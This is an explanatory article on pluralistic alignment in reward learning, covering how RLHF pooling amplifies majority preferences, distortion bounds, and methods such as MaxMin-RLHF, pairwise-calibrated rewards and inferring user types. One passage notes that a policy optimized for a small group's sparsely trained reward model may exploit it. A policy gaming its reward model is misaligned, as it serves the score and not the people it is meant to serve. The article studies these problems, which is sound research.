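A reward model that outputs a normal distribution or a fixed set of quantiles is limited in the shapes it can represent. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a shape in advance by using diffusion, a technique from image generators. The reward model starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a set of scores, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Each run gives one sample, and 32 runs give an approximate distribution.

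Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples with scores for some of 19 attributes, and another on 273,000 comparisons. Because comparisons contain no scores, the researchers gave every preferred answer the same score and every rejected answer a score one point lower. This makes peaks in the second version's distributions hard to interpret. A mediocre answer that beats worse answers and loses to better ones would receive both scores, so its distribution might have two peaks even if everyone agrees that it is mediocre.

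They tested the version trained on attribute scores against HelpSteer2's individual ratings, in which several people scored the same answer from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, ratings differed by at least 2 points on 43% of the answers. The predicted distributions were closer to people's ratings than a single overall distribution applied to every answer. For helpfulness, the average distance was 0.80 points for the predictions and 1.03 for the overall distribution. For correctness, it was 0.85 and 1.02. But on two other measures of distance, the overall distribution was slightly better for correctness.

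The model's helpfulness distributions also had several peaks more often when people disagreed.

| Human ratings of helpfulness | Predicted distributions with several peaks |
|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The model picked up some information about human disagreement even though its training data had only one score per attribute for each answer. But the peaks in its predicted distributions are too weak a signal for a developer to tell whether a particular answer divides people. Based on these figures, the chance that people's ratings differ by at least 2 points is about 53% when the predicted distribution has several peaks, compared with 43% for answers in general.

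The spread was more useful for spotting doubtful decisions than for making better ones. On the RMB benchmark, setting aside the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from setting aside decisions between answers with nearly equal means, which an ordinary reward model could also do. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every test.

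A policy trained with this reward model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two ordinary reward models. Wang and colleagues' standard method gives the policy only the mean score, so this result doesn't show that the spread helps.

### What repeated labels add

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices between two answers determine only how many people choose each one. Those choices can't show how much of the split is lasting disagreement, how much is random, and how much comes from people with no preference. The table applies these results to three groups of ten people, each of which chooses answer A over answer B 80% of the time.

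| Group | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight always choose A, two always choose B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A four times in five | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Six always choose A, four have no preference and toss a coin | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Asking the same people twice distinguishes these groups. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, each person has an average choice, and the variance of these averages measures lasting disagreement. This variance is twice the gap between the two disagreement percentages, or 0.64, 0 and 0.24 in the three groups. Allowing people to decline identifies those with no preference. A developer therefore needs both repeated labels and an option to decline to measure lasting disagreement and lack of preference.

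Repeated labels have their own problems. Annotators who remember their first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which makes a random choice look like a firm view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that a preference can also be real but weak, and change with the context. And someone with a mistaken belief will give the same wrong answer twice, so lasting disagreement doesn't always come from a difference in values.

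The method also needs a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only in simulations, with 512 ordinary labels for each pair of answers and up to 64 of each additional kind. A rule for choosing whether to average the disagreement away, personalize the answer or ask again did little better than chance with the ordinary labels alone, but was reliable when both additional kinds were included. No developer could collect that many labels for every pair, so a reward model would have to learn from similar pairs.

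Annotators may not have to answer the same question twice, though. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimation method can reliably recover the variance of people's rewards from anonymous comparisons, but that linking two labels from the same person is enough to estimate it. The labels can concern different prompts. A network learns how likely one person is to make both choices, then estimates how likely that person would be to choose response A twice if asked the same question twice. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, this estimate gives the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p. The slope of the sigmoid converts this into an approximate variance of rewards.

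Rankings can provide the same kind of link, because someone who ranks three answers makes three connected choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers rather than comparisons of two.

Single labels with no names attached can be enough to measure disagreement when the developer already knows how people choose. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers the separate preferences of two simulated annotators from such labels, after assuming the correct model of their behaviour. The mean-and-variance reward model likewise gets its spread by assuming that values are normally distributed and independent. With real people, nobody knows which assumption is correct, and single labels can't fully check it. A distribution fitted to single labels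 may therefore suggest where people disagree, but measuring how much they disagree requires repeated labels or a record of who gave them.

### Who holds which view

Even a perfect distribution for each answer doesn't show who holds which view. In the running example, eight of ten people score A at +2 and two score it at −2, while eight score B at −2 and two score it at +2. The two distributions don't show that the people who dislike A are the ones who like B, so a developer can't use them to decide who should get each answer.

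The score distributions also don't show whether the same people object to two answers. Suppose someone corrects a small error in A, and all ten people score the new version 0.1 higher. Everyone then prefers it to the original. A model that draws the two scores independently predicts that only 84% will, because it sometimes pairs a critic's score for the new version with a supporter's score for the old one. If the model uses normal distributions, the prediction falls to 52%.

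Each expert in Zhou and colleagues' model scores both answers, which could preserve the link between one person's judgments of the two. But the formula that trains the router combines every expert's score for one answer with every expert's score for the other, as if different people had judged them. A set of complete reward models can keep the link. Pairwise calibration weights the models in such a set so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of models preferring each answer matches the share of people who prefer it.

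A distribution of ratings doesn't show who gave each one, and this matters most over many prompts. Suppose a system answers five questions for the same ten people, and each answer pleases eight of them and disappoints two. If a different two people are disappointed each time, everyone gets one bad answer. If the same two are disappointed every time, they get five bad answers and the others get none. The distributions are identical in both cases, so a policy trained on them earns the same reward.

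## What pooling preferences does to minorities

Pooling means fitting one reward to everyone's judgments without recording who gave them. The minority's choices still affect the fitted reward, but training the policy can then remove almost all of their influence. Pooled comparisons can also mislead a developer whose only goal is to serve people well on average.

### From four to one to a million to one

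Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives the two equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a score gap of log 4, and the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies starting probabilities by exp(r/β), so the odds of A against B become

exp((log 4)/β) = 4^(1/β)

At β = 0.1 this is 4^10, or about a million to one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers. The best policy gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

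π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer y. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the policy gives A when the starting model favours neither answer.

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Nearly 100% |

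Majority-vote labels make the effect stronger, because a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward fitted to such labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

The rule describes the best possible policy, and real training may stop well short of it. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives B a million times as often as A, the two factors cancel at β = 0.1. The prompt can also reveal what someone wants. If the people who like detail usually ask for it, the reward model can learn to score thorough answers higher on their prompts, and the split largely disappears. Shrinking all the rewards weakens the amplification just as raising β would, because only the ratio of the reward to β affects the result.

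Amplification is also useful when the disagreement is noise. If everyone prefers A but makes a careless choice one time in five, a policy that always gives A is right. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite earlier work that attributes much of the disagreement to random error. They suspect this noise is one reason their method, which can reproduce the split among annotators, performed best when it still favoured the majority somewhat.

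### How much average welfare the comparisons can hide

A count of who prefers what leaves out how much each person cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage this can do. They assume that each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and they define distortion as

(highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach) ÷ (average utility of the learned policy)

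for the population on which this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

In their model, a person with utilities u1 and u2 for two answers picks the first with probability σ(η(u1 − u2)), where η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At η = 10, someone with utilities of 1 and 0 almost never picks the worse answer, while someone with utilities of 0.05 and 0 picks it 38% of the time.

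No training method can avoid distortion entirely if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population like the one below, where η = 10.

| Group | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of every other answer | How often they pick A over another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 19.7% | 1 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
| Everyone else | 80.3% | 0 | 0.05 | 38% |

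Every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons, so the data look like coin tosses. With many answers to choose from, no method can find A except by luck, even though its average utility is 0.197, 4.9 times the others' 0.040. This difference doesn't show up in the comparisons because the enthusiasts care 20 times as much as everyone else but can't pick A more than 100% of the time.

Making the majority's preference even weaker brings the ratio up to a limit of

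(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

and no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this from one comparison per person. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves it exactly. NLHF doesn't fit a score. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average when people compare their answers. Ordinary RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far the policy may move, its worst case lies somewhere between the last two columns of the table.

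| η | Choices of the better answer when utilities are 1 and 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices allow more distortion because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. An unreliable chooser splits their choices more evenly when the difference in utility is small than when it is large, but someone who always picks the better answer chooses the same way in both cases.

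### When the starting model changes the result

RLHF can do far worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their construction works with the following numbers, again at η = 10.

| Answer | Utility for one person in 5,000 | Utility for everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
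| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as A or B. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Nearly everyone prefers C to both, but the few people who favor B choose it over C so consistently that B wins slightly more often than A (0.025% of the time against 0.022%). B therefore gets the higher reward. A would beat B in 73% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to change the result.

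Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. The KL limit lets the policy shift between A and B but keeps it from giving C much more often. RLHF trains the policy to give B, and average utility is about 1/500 of what it would be with A. This harms the majority, so pooling doesn't always favour the larger group.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues give a more favourable account of RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. In the example, C makes up nearly all of the answers compared and almost none of the starting model's answers. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, they find that in a representative range of settings distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B is a limit on the mismatch, measured on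 a logarithmic scale. If people compare answers drawn from the starting model, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

A developer who collects fresh comparisons of the starting model's own answers therefore avoids the worst of the problem, but one who reuses someone else's dataset may not. Both sets of results describe worst cases under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, and neither estimates the welfare loss from a real chatbot.

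### A good average and a badly served group

Distortion measures only average utility, so even a perfect result can leave a minority with nothing. For example, if 80% of people have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, and the other 20% have the reverse, always giving answer A maximizes the average but leaves the 20% with zero utility.

| Policy | Average for the 80% | Average for the 20% | Overall average | Distortion ratio |
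|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| A for the 80%, B for the 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

When the groups care equally, the amplification that removes B from the policy's answers also maximizes the average utility that a single policy for everyone can achieve, because giving B more often would lose the majority more than the minority would gain. Any objection to it must therefore be about fairness or the failure to give different people different answers. The last policy beats the benchmark because the benchmark allows only one policy for everyone.

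A developer might prefer a more egalitarian goal, but the usual data may not be enough to pursue one. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences. As with measuring lasting disagreement, two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

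*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies distortion to each group separately. It compares a group's average utility with what the group would get from the best single policy for that group alone. By this standard, always giving A is perfect for the 80% and infinitely bad for the 20%.

One system can provably match NLHF's guarantee for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, provided it has a record of which groups each user belongs to. The guarantee improves when the members of a group want similar things, and approaches 1 if they share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows. But its precision depends on the number of comparisons from each group. For a group that makes up 2% of users, reaching the same precision as for the whole population takes roughly 50 times as many comparisons from all users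 combined.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained several policies for choosing a coffee, and measured the results on people whose data they had held back. The six groups were everyone and five overlapping groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For a second test, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each one. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group in each test.

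| Policy | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| No training (all options equally likely) | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| NLHF on pooled comparisons | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Their method without group labels | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Their method with group labels | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Training on the pooled coffee comparisons raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group did better with no training. Pooled training on the blue-sky answers helped the worst-off group. Two of those six answers were factually wrong and few of the simulated raters liked them best, so much of the gain came from avoiding them. Pooling seems less harmful when people share a standard than when they differ in taste.

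Both tests were exploratory. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, and the blue-sky ratings came from a machine. Neither test trained a language model, and neither pooled method was ordinary RLHF.

### Why a better reward model may not help

A reward model with richer features can tell more answers apart, but it may then have to fit preferences that no single score can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates this with a majority cycle like the one behind Arrow's theorem. Answer A beats answer B by two to one, B beats answer C by the same margin, and C beats A.

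To fit a two-thirds majority, the winner's score must be log 2 higher than the loser's. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. But the score differences around any cycle must add up to zero, so no scores fit all three majorities. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. Embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish answers people treat differently. Agreement cost comes from preferences that the model can distinguish but can't fit with one score. In the example, the avoidable error is the same size whether or not the features distinguish the first answer from the third, but it is all agreement cost if they do and all embedding loss if they don't.

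As the features became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, both in tests with simulated preferences and in tests with people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot dialogues. The total error was often lowest at a middle level of detail. If richer features keep every distinction that the simpler ones make, they can't by themselves raise the lowest achievable total, because the model could ignore the additions. A higher total must then come from limits on the scores or from imperfect fitting. A safer conclusion is that better features stop helping once the remaining error comes from the conflict between preferences.

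Limited features can also lead a reward model to contradict a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward calculated as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and fitting them may mean getting a unanimous pair wrong to get many others right.

However, agreement cost doesn't measure harm to minorities. An 80–20 split over two answers has no agreement cost, because a reward gap of log 4 fits it perfectly. The policy can still stop giving the minority's answer.

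### Evidence from annotators

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how much support is left out when a single answer wins. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. A person could accept all three answers. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

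On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more answers had majority support, meaning at least two of the three people accepted each one. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most accepted answer discards others with majority support. The third answer, for example, came first on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

The 79% is no evidence that groups with different outlooks supported different answers, because participants accepted most of what they saw. They marked 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%, as acceptable. If every judgment were an independent coin toss with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have two or more answers with majority support. The tally of first places is also fragile, because 44 prompts had a tie for first.

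The written reasons are better evidence for the paper's argument. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted practical advice on corporate life. Two also accepted an answer about national identity and language, because it explained the tension between the two. But people who accept both answers lose little if a chatbot gives only one. A minority loses when it rejects the winning answer but would have accepted another, and the headline figure doesn't count such cases. The sample is very small, and Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A reward model could score both answers highly, although a strongly optimized policy might still give the slightly higher-scoring one almost every time.

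*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines majority voting in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. On 43% of the divided test posts, all three annotators found the post harmful but disagreed about whether it was hateful or only offensive.

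The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, to classify the posts. The first learned from majority labels and the second from the proportions of the three votes. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label.

| Training labels | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive posts |
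|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions of votes | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate annotators | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Some drop in accuracy on divided posts is unavoidable because the label itself is in dispute. When three annotators split two to one, one of them chosen at random would match the majority label only 67% of the time, and disagreeing with the majority isn't necessarily a mistake. Muhumuza and colleagues nevertheless treat the drop as a failure that none of the three methods repaired.

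The differences in confidence are more informative. When their predictions differed from the majority label, the model trained on majority labels was much more confident than the model trained on each annotator's labels separately. The majority labels left out the fact that these posts were contentious. Keeping the annotators separate during training preserved some of that information, even though the outputs for each annotator were averaged at the end.

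Carelessness probably doesn't explain all the disagreement about hateful and offensive posts. Annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions, and pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as pairs who chose the same one. This suggests that many of them noticed the same insult but judged its severity differently. With only three annotators per post, Muhumuza and colleagues can't separate lasting differences in judgment from noise. They also didn't test RLHF, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Researchers could check whether the same people repeatedly lose the vote, because HateXplain records which annotator gave each label, but it doesn't record which communities those people belong to.

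## Methods that keep separate rewards for separate groups

If developers record who gave each judgment, they can fit a separate reward model to each group. But a user still gets one reply to each prompt, so someone has to decide how the separate rewards determine that reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, although some of their links to voting theory are not yet settled practice. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that developers have not yet applied these methods to widely available models.

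The table compares pooling with four alternatives in the running example, where eight people prefer the short answer A, two prefer the thorough answer B, and C is a compromise.

| Approach | Who gets which answer | Average score for the eight | Average score for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, with strong optimization | Everyone gets A | +2 | −2 |
| Serve the worst-off group | Everyone gets A and B equally often, or C | 0 | 0 |
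| Match the population | Everyone gets A 80% of the time and B 20% | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Let the user choose, or infer the user's type | The eight get A, the two get B | +2 | +2 |
| Show several views | Everyone gets A and B in one reply | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply |

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced the method that later work usually takes as its starting point. It first sorts annotators into groups by their choices:

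1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups settle.

The developer needs to know which choices came from the same person, but nothing else about that person. The policy then maximizes

lowest group average of r_u(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

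where r_u is the reward for group u. Each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy toward that group's reward.

In the example, the group of two people counts as much as the group of eight, and A and B each add to one group's reward exactly what they subtract from the other's. The lower of the two groups' average rewards is therefore highest, at 0, when the policy gives A and B equally often or never gives either. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the KL penalty favors it over the other policies that reach 0, so training leaves it unchanged.

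As with ensembles, the result also depends on where each reward model's zero lies. If we add 10 to all the eight people's scores, the other two always look worse off, so the policy learns to give everyone B. A developer has to set a common zero first, for instance by shifting each group's scores so that the starting model's answers average 0.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method only on simulated groups. In a small experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with the new method wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because the two preferences are compatible.

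In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from three pairs of groups with different preferences. It also judged whether each policy's answers beat those of the 7-billion-parameter starting model. The table shows how often they did, as win rates for groups A and B in each pair. The ratios give the number of group A annotators per group B annotator.

| Training | Pair 1, A / B | Pair 2, A / B | Pair 3, A / B |
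|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The single reward clearly served group B worse when that group was small. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its rewards from evenly split groups, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. In that row, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for group B was 2 to 8 points, which could be chance with 50 prompts.

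*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examined how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the minority is small. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so a small group gets an inaccurate reward model. In the paper's repeat of the film-review experiment, the minority needed a share of about 20% to nearly match the majority.

Their alternative trains one set of features on everyone's comparisons and gives each group only a few weights of its own for combining them. They tested it on film reviews, where both groups liked brevity and the minority also wanted a positive tone, and on school maths problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority elaborate ones. Formulas and automatic classifiers stood in for people in both tests. The table shows the minority's average score.

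| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods scored well below policies trained on the true rewards, which reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing features helped most when the minority had little data. On maths, sharing did worse at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the shared features blurred preferences that the minority had enough data to express.

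These results are also relevant to reward hacking. If the worst-off group is small, much of the training may optimize the policy against the reward model with the least training data, which is probably the easiest to exploit.

### Matching the population

In 2025, Halpern, Micha and colleagues proposed a different goal, pairwise calibration, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. If 80% of people prefer A to B, reward functions with 80% of the total weight should too. A weighted set of reward functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if

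average of (weighted share of reward functions preferring y1 − share of people preferring y1)² ≤ ε

over prompts and pairs of the starting model's answers. The developer needs several judgments of each pair but doesn't need to know who gave them.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions required grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are. A simple way to see this is to draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers the first of two answers, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people it is at most 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points.

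In practice nobody knows people's full reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard even for one prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one model at a time. The first model learns to predict the share of people who prefer each answer. Each later model learns to correct the remaining error, and the weights are then refitted.

They tested this with 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets. Human annotators judged the answers in three of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR), and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used scores from ten reward models. Sets of two to four reward models often matched the observed shares better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

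That is a fairly low bar, because a single ranking must fully favor one answer in every pair. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict an 80–20 split, using the gap between the two answers' scores. But with a set of reward functions, each can train its own policy, so the minority's answer need not disappear under strong optimization. Halpern and colleagues didn't train these policies. They had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed considerably. Some of that variety may be noise, since the later models learn from the earlier ones' errors.

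A calibrated set can also fail to give people the answers they like best. In the running example, 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C, and 80% prefer C to B. Both sets below match all three figures exactly.

| Rankings in the set | Gives A | Gives B | Gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% rank A, C, B; 20% rank B, C, A | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% rank A, C, B; 20% rank A, B, C; 20% rank C, B, A | 80% | 0% | 20% |

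The first set reflects the ten people, but the second never gives B, which two of them like best, and gives C one time in five, although nobody likes it best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell from judgments of pairs how many people would put each answer first. They would have to ask people to rank several answers or pick the best one.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward functions that conflict unusually often with the population's preferences, in case they represent extreme views. This can also remove an ordinary minority's reward function. In the example, the majority's ranking conflicts with a randomly chosen person's preference 20% of the time, and the minority's ranking 80%. A cutoff of three times the lowest possible rate, or 60%, removes the minority's ranking, and everyone gets A.

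Even with the first set, the choice of policy doesn't depend on who is asking. When the system picks a policy at random for each request, the two people who want detail get the short answer 80% of the time, and the eight who want a short answer get the long one 20% of the time.

### Letting the user choose, or inferring the user's type

The system can satisfy everyone in the example by giving A to the eight and B to the two. The simplest way to do this is to let users pick a setting. If they don't, the system has to infer what they want from their earlier choices.

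In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict which of two new options a person will prefer, given a few of that person's past comparisons. The model doesn't have to be retrained for each person.

One proof shows that a simplified transformer given only choices will mispredict some people however many examples it gets, because choices reveal little about how strong a strong preference is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling a reward gap from 4 to 8 raises the probability of choosing the better option only from 98.2% to 99.97%. Under the same assumptions, standard statistical methods could still recover one person's reward from unlimited choices by that person, so the proof doesn't show that choices are insufficient in general.

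Sun and colleagues add response time, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In their model of decision-making,

reward gap = ½ × (average choice)/(average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 roughly halves the response time, so timing reveals what the choices hide.

The first test used simulated people whose preferences differed from those in training. Using response times raised accuracy from 78% to 89% with the simplified transformer and from 69% to 88% with GPT-2, an older language model. The second test used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from people treated as a new type, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. Choosing food is quite different from judging chatbot answers, where response time also depends on how long the answers take to read.

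Guessing each person's type with 70% accuracy would not be enough to help the ten people on average. If the system guesses correctly with probability q, the average score is 4q − 2, which exceeds the 1.2 from giving everyone A only if q is above 80%. A system that takes the 8–2 split into account would do at least as well as always giving A, but at 70% accuracy it would do so by ignoring the signal. Evidence that is right 70% of the time favours "wants detail" by 7 to 3, which can't outweigh starting odds of 4 to 1 against it, so both minority users would still get A. Asking people directly avoids this problem.

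### Showing several views in one answer

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for an AI system to reflect different views.

- **Overton pluralism:** the system gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or in one combined reply. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The developer may add other limits, such as safety rules. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
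- **Steerable pluralism:** when a user or developer specifies a perspective or value, the system's answers faithfully reflect it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Pairwise-calibrated rewards can support all three definitions, because the developer can show answers from every policy, pick the policy that suits the user, or sample a policy according to its weight. MaxMin-RLHF doesn't fit any of the definitions neatly, because its goal is a single policy that no group finds too bad.

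An Overton-pluralistic reply to the ten people would give the short answer first and the details below it. The eight could stop after the short answer, and the two would get the details they want. This is better than C if the short answer is complete by itself, but people who dislike long replies may still rate it lower.

Combining views works well for advice on a contested question, where users can weigh the considerations themselves. It works less well when the system has to act, because no reply can both refuse a request and carry it out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave, and found that some wanted safety restrictions while others rejected them.

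Each definition also leaves the developer with a decision. Under Overton pluralism, the developer must decide which answers are reasonable, and accepting too many gives weak positions equal standing with strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steerable pluralism requires the developer to list the permitted perspectives, and it may reduce groups to stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires the developer to choose a population, and opinions common in that population appear often even if they are harmful.

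### Comparing the rules on the same data

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several rules for combining groups' rewards in federated training, where each group keeps its data on its own computers and sends only rewards to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. The survey answers came from real people, but the rewards came from a model trained to predict each country's answers.

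A 2-billion-parameter policy learned to rank the possible answers to survey questions by how popular they would be with a typical group. The server combined the countries' rewards by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by an adaptive rule that gave more weight to countries whose rewards had been low so far. For the results in the table, both the reward and the test score measured how many positions in the ranking were right. The fairness index is 1 when all countries get the same reward.

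| Rule | Average score | Worst-off country's score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Highest reward | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Lowest reward | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the most equal rewards, but the worst-off country did best under the plain average. (The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-off group, but its results table lists that figure as the average.) The lowest-reward rule did no better for the countries it was meant to protect, possibly because it takes the lowest reward on each question separately, so training may optimize for a different country from question to question. MaxMin-RLHF optimizes for the group with the lowest average reward. On many other measures the rules differed by only a few hundredths, so this experiment gives little reason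 to prefer one over another.

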